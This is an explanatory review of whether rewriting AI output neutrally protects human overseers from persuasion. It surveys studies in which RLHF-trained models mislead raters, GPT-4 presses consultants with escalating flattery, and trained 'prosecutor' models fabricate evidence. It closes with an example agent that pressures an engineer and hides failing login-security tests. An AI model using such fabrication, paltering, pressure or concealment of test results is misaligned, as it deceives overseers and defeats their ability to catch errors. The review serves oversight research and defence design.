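# Can neutral restatement protect human overseers from persuasive AI outputs?

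## How persuasive AI output can mislead an overseer, and how protection is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check an AI system's outputs and step in when it goes wrong. This depends on overseers being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Language models argue fluently and confidently for whatever answer they give, which can lead overseers to approve wrong answers. One proposed defence, neutral restatement, rewrites the AI's message before the overseer sees it, keeping the claims and removing the rhetoric. Few trials have tested this directly on overseers, so much of the evidence comes from related defences, and often from tests on members of the public or AI judges.

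### Who the overseers are

An overseer is anyone who judges AI output in order to rate, approve or reject it. Overseers include raters, whose scores developers use to train models; staff who approve an AI agent's work, such as a change to a program or a payment; and auditors, who review outputs afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts oversight by its time scale and purpose. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient does real-time oversight, a developer who watches for declining performance over many cases does systemic oversight, and a hospital's compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

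An output that misleads a staff member may let one bad action through. The effects can extend further when it misleads a rater, because training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those the rater approved.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by good reasons or bad. A coding agent that wants an engineer to approve a change can persuade with a relevant fact, such as that a test that used to fail now passes. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. The agent would be manipulating the engineer if it added that the release is an hour away and that any competent engineer would have signed off by now. Deception is a kind of manipulation that creates a false belief, as when the agent reports that every test passed although it never ran the tests.

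These distinctions follow El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), who admit in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that the distinctions are hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation. They define manipulative output by its likely effect on a reader's reasoning, so an evaluator can apply the definition without deciding what a language model intends.

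Honest reasons can also mislead people. In another of their cases, someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An overseer who reads only true statements can approve a wrong answer in the same way, if the statements that count against it are missing.

### Why training on approval may reward the convincing answer

Developers train many chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and training pushes the chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that this process tends to blur: whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried person approves it, and what score the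 reward model gives it. Training acts directly only on the score. If raters tend to trust an assertive tone, the reward model learns to score that tone highly, and the chatbot can then gain reward by sounding assertive without getting more answers right.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on human raters. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the reading task, from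 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one built on public chatbot ratings, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. In the first of those set-ups, the raters' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than random guessing.

The raters were still trying after RLHF, when they again used the full three minutes and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. They were misled largely by substance: invented statistics, quotations chosen to support the wrong answer, arguments that no longer contradicted themselves, and tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater had time to write. Tone-stripping, the lightest form of restatement, would have left most of this in place because it removes only emotion, urgency, flattery and shows of confidence.

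These figures are no longer a good estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. During training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Bluffing is close to the best available policy under those conditions. When they repaired one of the reading experiments, correctness rose along with reward, though the repair also involved switching to a newer model and letting it reason before answering.

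Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the trial with human raters or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were milder. The original team replied that the restrictions were realistic, since busy raters cannot check long documents either. Neither side denies that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but it is still unclear how much of the measured effect would remain in a properly built training run.

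Other experiments also support the existence of this incentive but leave that question open. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings from users reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses that earned a perfect rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading by means of true statements) also became substantially more frequent. That result does not show how many readers believed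 the answers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) describes a more direct way to test what a model is aiming at. Researchers fine-tune the model on synthetic documents so that it holds one belief about what its grader rewards and a conflicting belief about what its users or developers want, then observe which belief its behaviour follows. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. The later versions' behaviour followed the belief about the grader more.

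Recent evidence also suggests that raters are not the only source of persuasive habits in models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, in three open models at each stage of training. Most of it was present before the models had learned from any preference ratings. Preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Sycophancy differs from arguing well for a wrong answer, so this does not refute Wen and colleagues' hypothesis. It does suggest that improving the ratings would leave many persuasive habits in place, and that overseers will need some protection when they read model outputs.

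### What happens when an overseer pushes back

A study of 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) shows how questioning an AI, the obvious protection against being misled by it, can go wrong. The consultants used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

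In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended its answers more intensely, in three steps, as consultants kept challenging them. At the first challenge, it produced more statistics and other material supporting its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but did not change its recommendation. Further questioning brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One reply apologised "for the confusion" and then blamed the problem on financial data that the consultant had supposedly failed to supply.

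The study provides evidence about professionals doing something close to real oversight, which is rare in the field. But it catalogues tactics without measuring how often they worked, and the model is old. A more serious objection, from the commentator Stephen Downes, is that the brand task may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, defending a recommendation against a sceptical questioner is not obviously a fault, and the study can't show that consultants who gave in used bad judgment.

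The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and to prompt the model for neutral, academic responses instead of confident, narrative ones. They also suggest running separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another AI's output. Asking for neutral responses is similar to restatement, except that the persuading model itself does the rewriting. This advice is a recommendation rather than a result of the study.

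### The defences

In neutral restatement, a step separate from the persuading model rewords its message, and the overseer reads only the new version. Forewarning leaves the message unchanged but tells people, before they read it, that it may be meant to persuade or mislead them. Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people weakened examples of manipulation with refutations so that they resist manipulation later, though researchers dispute whether it improves their judgment or only makes them warier. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. A second AI can also give warnings during the conversation.

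### Telling better judgment from greater suspicion

Any of these defences could appear to work just by making people distrustful. An overseer who rejects every answer never approves a wrong one, but is useless. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory is a standard tool in psychology for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes".

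The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of how sound it is. Right answers seem sounder on average, but impressions vary, so those of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The judge accepts any answer that seems sounder than a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those centres, so a higher c means a stricter judge.

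We can calculate both from the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (the correct rejection rate) and the share of right answers that the judge rejects (the false rejection rate).

d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ × [z(correct rejection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 74% becomes about 0.64, and 90% becomes about 1.28. Percentages below 50% become negative in the same way, so 26% becomes about -0.64. The formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread.

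Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The correct rejection rate is 50% and the false rejection rate is 10%, so d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and c is half of 0 + (−1.28), or −0.64, which means the judge is lenient. With a defence in place, the same judge accepts 74% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers has almost halved, but d′ is 0.64 − (−0.64), or about 1.29, which is almost unchanged. The judge has only become stricter, with c rising from −0.64 to 0.

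A defence that really helped would cut acceptance of wrong answers to the same 26% and leave acceptance of right answers at 90%.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the answers are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defence | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% | 86% |
| After a defence that only adds suspicion | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0 | 74% | 74% |
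| After a defence that improves discrimination | 90% | 26% | 1.92 | −0.32 | 82% | 88% |

Accuracy alone hides the difference. Many experiments make half the answers wrong, and there the merely suspicious judge gains four points. Where only a tenth of the answers are wrong, the same change costs twelve. Out of 1,000 such answers, the added suspicion stops 24 more wrong ones and throws out 144 more right ones, a trade of six to one. That may be worth making if the errors are dangerous enough. It is still a decision about costs, which an organisation could make just by telling its reviewers to be stricter, with no rewriting or training at all. (Someone who approved every answer without reading would score 90% in this second setting and beat all three judges, which is a good reason not to rank overseers by accuracy when errors are rare.)

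Rating scales create a related problem because people use them differently. Many studies of misinformation ask people to rate how reliable headlines seem from 1 to 7, then subtract the average for false headlines from the average for true ones. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that this gap can change even when people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones does not. In the paper's model, the distributions of perceived reliability for true and false headlines stay one standard deviation apart. Yet the gap rises from 0.997 to 1.184 when people use the scale cautiously, and to 2.180 when they choose mostly 1s and 7s. Similarly, when Higham moved from Canada to Britain as a lecturer, he had to re-mark a batch of essays to lower the average from about 70% to about 62%, although his opinion of the essays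 had not changed.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of shift in AI judges. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. With more detailed accounts, the judges rejected more good recommendations. The false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, but barely moved in two models from Anthropic. Detection of bad recommendations stayed between 99.3% and 100% across all five models. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always on the screen, so we can learn little from the experiment about well-hidden errors. *Beyond Accuracy* also gives c the opposite sign, so lower values mean more rejection. When detection is already near its ceiling,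 extra false rejections also lower the calculated d′, so it is safer to look at the two rates themselves.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. When shown only the answer, participants accepted 61% of right answers and about 53% of wrong ones. Adding an explanation that argued the answer was correct raised these rates to 75% and about 58%. With an explanation that argued both for and against the answer, the rates were 68% and about 47%.

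In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who read the model's raw reasoning and those who read a for-and-against explanation reached the same accuracy, 60.4%. Calculated from the reported rates, d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.58 with raw reasoning and 0.54 with the for-and-against explanation, up from 0.19 with the bare answer. These figures do not quite support the paper's conclusion that only the for-and-against explanation genuinely improved this ability. Raw reasoning did make people more lenient in accepting answers (criterion c of about −0.42), while the for-and-against explanation left leniency about the same as with the bare answer (about −0.19). With 25 people per group and eight answers each, chance could account for much of this, including the apparent gains over the bare answer.

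Much of the research on persuasion does not measure how often people reject wrong answers or how often they reject right ones. Instead, researchers ask members of the public how far they agree with a statement, show them a message, and ask again. If a warning halves the change in agreement, readers have resisted the message, but whether they should have depends on whether the message was right. Higham and colleagues raise the same complaint about a trial of inoculation videos, which tested viewers only on statements that did contain manipulation and so could not show whether they had also begun to see manipulation in honest statements. To show that a warning or video improves judgment, researchers have to include both right and wrong answers in a trial and measure how often people reject each.

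## What makes AI text persuasive: claims, volume and tone

Neutral restatement can remove only the persuasive effect of a message's wording. Suppose an engineer approves a faulty change because the AI's summary sounded certain and made the decision seem urgent. A neutral version might have prevented the mistake. But if the engineer approved it because the summary gave fourteen plausible reasons, three of them false, a faithful rewrite would keep all fourteen. The value of restatement therefore depends on how much of a message's persuasiveness comes from its tone and how much from its claims.

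Nearly all the research on what makes AI text persuasive uses members of the public, who talk to a chatbot about politics or conspiracy theories and rate their agreement before and after. Early experiments mostly tested whether AI could match human persuaders. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven of them, with 17,422 participants, and found no overall difference between the two, though results varied widely between studies. Later experiments are larger, and in several of them researchers changed what the AI did, which gives a better idea of what makes it persuasive.

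### Counting claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. They instructed the model to persuade the participant of a set position on one of 707 issues, in a conversation of 2 to 10 turns. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

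The model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random, on how to persuade. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to argue from the listener's own moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a campaigning technique based on long, sympathetic conversations. The "information" instruction, which was to concentrate on facts and evidence, worked best. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and moral arguments did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the researchers knew about each person added less than half a point on average.

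The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. The number of claims per conversation, or claim density, was highest under the information instruction. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and fewer than 10 without it. Across all conditions in the three experiments, including different models and training methods, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models with their developers' own training, the figure was 75%.

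This is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomised only the instructions, and a model told to supply facts may also write more and sound more expert. The correlation between claim density and persuasion averaged 0.76, but with only eight strategies to compare, the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

Claims also became less accurate as their number rose. Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. The information instruction lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

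Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the falsehoods did not make the models more persuasive. One model became no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. A model that makes more claims may run short of true ones. This is a problem for anyone who has to judge the answer, because a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one.

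### Capping length and speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or human persuaders tried to influence members of the British public. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, and their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

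The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' length and pace. The normal version wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the restricted version had a target of about 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and only tied with the coached debaters. Its claim density fell from about 37 to about 12.

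Hackenburg and colleagues capped length and speed together, so the effect of length alone is unknown. A minute and a half between messages gives a reader time to think of objections, and they suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to argue back. Restatement can shorten messages, but it doesn't add a pause between them.

Other results from these experiments do suggest that the claims make AI text persuasive. After the cap, people's ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims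 that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

A confident tone did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, although it also used fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which emphatic words did help explain an AI's advantage over paid human persuaders. Both findings come from statistical analysis of text that varied in many ways at once, so experiments that change the wording but not the content can test tone more directly.

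The cap removed two thirds of the AI's claims but less than a third of its persuasive effect. Unconstrained AI shifted opinion by about 14 points compared with the control group, so the capped version must still have shifted it by nearly 10. At 0.30 points per claim, the rate in the 2025 experiments, losing 25 claims should have reduced the shift by 7.5 points. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that the first dozen claims account for much more of the effect than the next two dozen.

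### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to isolating what makes AI text persuasive. They recruited Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and had a GPT-4 model argue against it. In the standard version, belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. For other groups, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

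One group talked to a model instructed to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Persuasion may not explain all of that drop, since people in a second experiment who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Another group talked to a model instructed to inform rather than persuade, while still supplying facts and counterarguments. Belief in that group fell by 11.6 points, slightly more than in the standard version.

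The informing condition is the closest this research comes to tone-stripping, but the model in that condition wrote an informative argument from the start, whereas a restatement step edits an existing persuasive argument. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found a similar result with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. An AI corrected these claims in conversations tailored either to information or to values, and the two versions did not differ significantly in effect. Both included fact-checks, so the framing made little difference when the facts were present.

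One result from *Just the Facts* counts against the view that volume matters. When the researchers told the model to be "as short as possible while still being persuasive", it wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, if anything more than without that instruction. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, but the uncertainty range makes it unlikely that the shorter messages reduced the effect by more than about 1.5 points.

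This may be compatible with the result for the handicapped AI. The cut was milder, and nobody slowed the replies. If the first dozen claims account for most of the effect, going from 26 to 18 should reduce persuasion only slightly. In both experiments, the persuading model also chose which claims to keep, and presumably it kept its best. A separate rewriter might make better or worse choices.

### Arguing for the wrong side

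In those conversations, the AI mostly pushed people towards the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-checker with web access rated 91% of the theories false and scored the models' individual claims.

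| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
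| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Arguments against conspiracy theories were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for them. GPT-4o moved people about equally far in either direction. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive when arguing for the conspiracies, and Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against them. People who heard GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy rated its arguments as stronger than did people who heard it argue against one. However, large changes of mind in the first experiment were more often away from a theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points away and only 7% moving that far towards one. A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to raise belief.

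The third row is the most encouraging for protecting overseers. When instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments, GPT-4o lost nearly two thirds of its ability to promote conspiracies but kept most of its ability to debunk them. A defence that improves discrimination between right and wrong answers should likewise reduce persuasion towards false claims more than persuasion towards true ones, although the experiment measured belief rather than verdicts on answers.

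Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In these, it often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. Most of its claims were true, but it picked suggestive facts and left out their context, a tactic called paltering that *Machine Bullshit* also found in chatbots after RLHF. Even with standard GPT-4o, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

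An overseer can't rely on telling the persuading model to be accurate, since a model that reliably followed that instruction would need much less oversight. Correcting false claims afterwards is more realistic. After the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, reached 99% after talking to GPT-4o, and dropped to 10% after the correction.

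In the fourth experiment, corrections after conversations that argued against a conspiracy theory left the effect of those conversations in place, so people were not just agreeing with whichever AI spoke last. But the corrections in these experiments came immediately, from a system that had information about which side had been misleading. A reviewer who has approved a bad change usually has nobody to provide such a correction.

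### Rewarding a model for persuasion

The persuaders described so far followed instructions, but in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to persuade. They used trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model being trained played the prosecutor and a larger model played the juror, so no human judged the arguments. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn the juror reported how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutor earned reward according to how much that likelihood rose.

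After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were much more persuasive. Against a juror who started at 10%, the smaller model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims, meaning evidence that was not on the list, rose from about one per trial to more than six. Misrepresentation of real evidence also increased sharply, as did what the researchers call belief coercion, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Legitimate tactics such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward did not distinguish legitimate tactics from illegitimate ones, so training could increase either.

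Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with success here, but it gave no clear benefit with the human participants in the 2025 political experiments. An AI juror may be easier to fool with invented evidence than a person is, so the mix of tactics may differ with human raters. By the end of training, false information appeared in nearly every trial against the sceptical juror, compared with 73% of trials against the neutral one. If human raters have the same effect, making them more suspicious during training could lead models to fabricate more.

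Tone-stripping would delete the coercive lines but keep the invented witnesses. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues penalised the prosecutor for each misaligned tactic, the number of such tactics per trial fell by more than half, but most of the reduction was in coercion, and distortion of the facts was harder to remove. The penalties also limited the gain in persuasiveness over training to only about 27%.

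### Which experiments resemble an overseer's work

There is good reason to doubt that effects measured in paid surveys carry over to ordinary life. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

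Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that success in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world.

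An overseer's situation, however, is closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of passing remarks. Someone who opens an AI's justification in order to approve or reject its work is focused on one question and must reach a verdict soon. Covert persuasion can also still be strong. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot. When the chatbot actively promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, far more than when the books were only placed prominently, and only 17.9% detected the bias. Like an overseer, those people were making a decision at the time.

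These effects fade, but too slowly to stop a payment that someone approves in the meantime. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Covert persuasion over eight weeks resembles what a reviewer could face when an AI agent works on a project for months and slips reassurances into its routine updates. The tiny effect Kalla found is mildly encouraging for that case. But it may not carry over, because people hear about economic policy from many sources, while a reviewer may know little about the agent's work except what the agent reports.

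In other respects overseers should be harder to mislead than these participants. They can open the file or run the tests, and it is their job to catch errors. Unlike the participants in the debating experiments, they also know they are reading AI output. It is uncertain how much these advantages help, because none of the persuasion experiments asked people to accept or reject an answer they could check against evidence.

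### What to expect from restatement

If these findings carry over to overseers, tone-stripping should do little when a message persuades mainly through its claims. *Just the Facts* supports this, because the persuasive effect remained in its informing condition, which had no persuasive aim. Tone-stripping could help more with a message that is almost entirely pressure or flattery, since few claims would remain to persuade anyone.

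Shortening should do more, provided the cut is deep. The handicapped AI lost less than a third of its effect when it went from 37 claims to 12, even though a delay was added too, and the milder cut in *Just the Facts* produced no detectable loss. An AI usually argues that its answer is right whether or not it is, so removing arguments at random should reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. In signal detection terms, the criterion would rise and d′, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, would stay about the same. d′ could even fall, because a summary may leave out a false claim that contradicts the file and would have been a clue that the answer was wrong.

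Checking claims should help even more, because its effect depends on whether the claims are true. In the conspiracy experiments, 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it argued for a theory and 4.5% when it argued against one. A checker that marked false claims would mark far more in the misleading conversations, which would help readers distinguish them from the others. The checker in those experiments could search the web for evidence about well-known theories, but checking an agent's statements about private code or a company's accounts requires access to them.

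Checking claims would also be much less useful against a careful model. When GPT-4o was told to be accurate, its false claims fell to 5.9% when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 4.0% when it argued against one, so marking them would barely distinguish the two sides. It still raised belief in the conspiracies by 4.6 points. To counter that, someone would have to supply the facts the model had left out.

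## How a neutral restatement is made and what it leaves in

In neutral restatement, a second AI model, the rewriter, rewords the first AI's message before the overseer reads it. Some versions of this step remove much more than others, but a rewriter that sees only the message can't restore a fact that the first AI left out.

### The origin of the proposal

The idea goes back at least to *Risks from AI persuasion*, a late 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Barnes suggests that the safety community build a browser extension or augmented-reality tool that would remove the charisma and rhetoric from what people read and watch but keep the ideas. Barnes wanted people to start building such tools early and design them so that they could swap in stronger models later.

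Barnes made the suggestion in one sentence of a long post, and was thinking of ordinary people who face advertising, propaganda and AI companions rather than of overseers. It fits Barnes's guess, elsewhere in the post, that persuading most people is largely a matter of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and faked empathy or group loyalty. If that were right, removing the flourish would remove most of the danger. Later experiments are evidence against the guess, because most of the persuasion seems to come from the claims chatbots make. Barnes also named better fact-checking tools as a related area, and the later evidence suggests that these are more promising than restatement.

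Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that paraphrasing an AI's output to remove its rhetoric would help against persuasion that exploits people's biases, but would do little against deception or rational argument.

### The procedure

The rewriter separates the claims in the AI's message from the rhetoric and writes a new version. A check then compares the two versions, and the overseer receives the new one if the meaning is the same. Tools built for other purposes, such as removing bias from news or official documents, show how each step can work.

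To separate claims from rhetoric, a developer can ask the rewriter to list the rhetoric in a message before changing anything. The list also lets the developer check what the model identified as rhetoric. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, used similar prompts to remove opinions from product reviews. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) describes a more detailed tool that marks the exact position of each biased passage, gives the type and severity of the bias, explains the problem and suggests a neutral replacement.

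Separating a message's claims from its persuasive elements is hard. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example. A true statistic is a claim, but the choice to include it and leave out another can be the most persuasive part of the message.

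The rewriting step needs rules to stop the model from improving the text. *The "10th Juror"* (2026) gives instructions for neutralising sentences from Dutch policy documents. The model must make the smallest edits that remove the bias, and it may not add facts, actors, numbers, causal claims or assumptions. It must preserve every concrete fact "unless the factual wording itself is the biased framing". That exception is hard to avoid, but it leaves the difficult cases to the model's discretion.

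A check on a restatement has to measure both its neutrality and how much factual content it keeps, because deleting the whole text would also remove any bias. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) scores the two separately in its instructions for rating edits to Wikipedia sentences. One score records whether the edit fully fixes the neutrality problem without creating another that is just as bad. Another, from 1 to 5, records how much of the factual content survives, and the lowest mark means that key facts are missing, contradicted or invented. Both scores compare the new version with the old one and don't check whether the claims are true, so a neutral, faithful restatement of a false claim gets full marks.

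Finally, the overseer reads the restatement, and the organisation has to decide whether to keep the original available. An overseer who can open it may catch the rewriter's mistakes but will also be exposed to the rhetoric. In a conversation, the rewriter has to process every reply, not just the first. GPT-4 defended its recommendations most intensely when the BCG consultants challenged them, so later replies may need rewriting most.

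### One message, five variants

Suppose an AI agent has changed a company's website and needs an engineer's approval. It writes:

"We need your approval right now, because every hour of delay hurts our users. Every serious team would ship this today. The change makes the site load faster and 98% of the tests pass, so it is obviously safe."

Ten of the 500 tests fail. All ten check login security, but the agent doesn't mention that. The table shows what the engineer might read under each variant of restatement, with two versions of the last one.

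| Variant | What the engineer reads |
|---|---|
| Sentence paraphrase | Please approve this at once, since users suffer for as long as we wait. Any serious team would release it today. The site loads faster with this change and 98% of the tests succeed, so there is clearly no risk. |
| Tone-stripping | The agent requests approval. The change makes the site load faster and 98% of the tests pass, so the agent considers it safe. |
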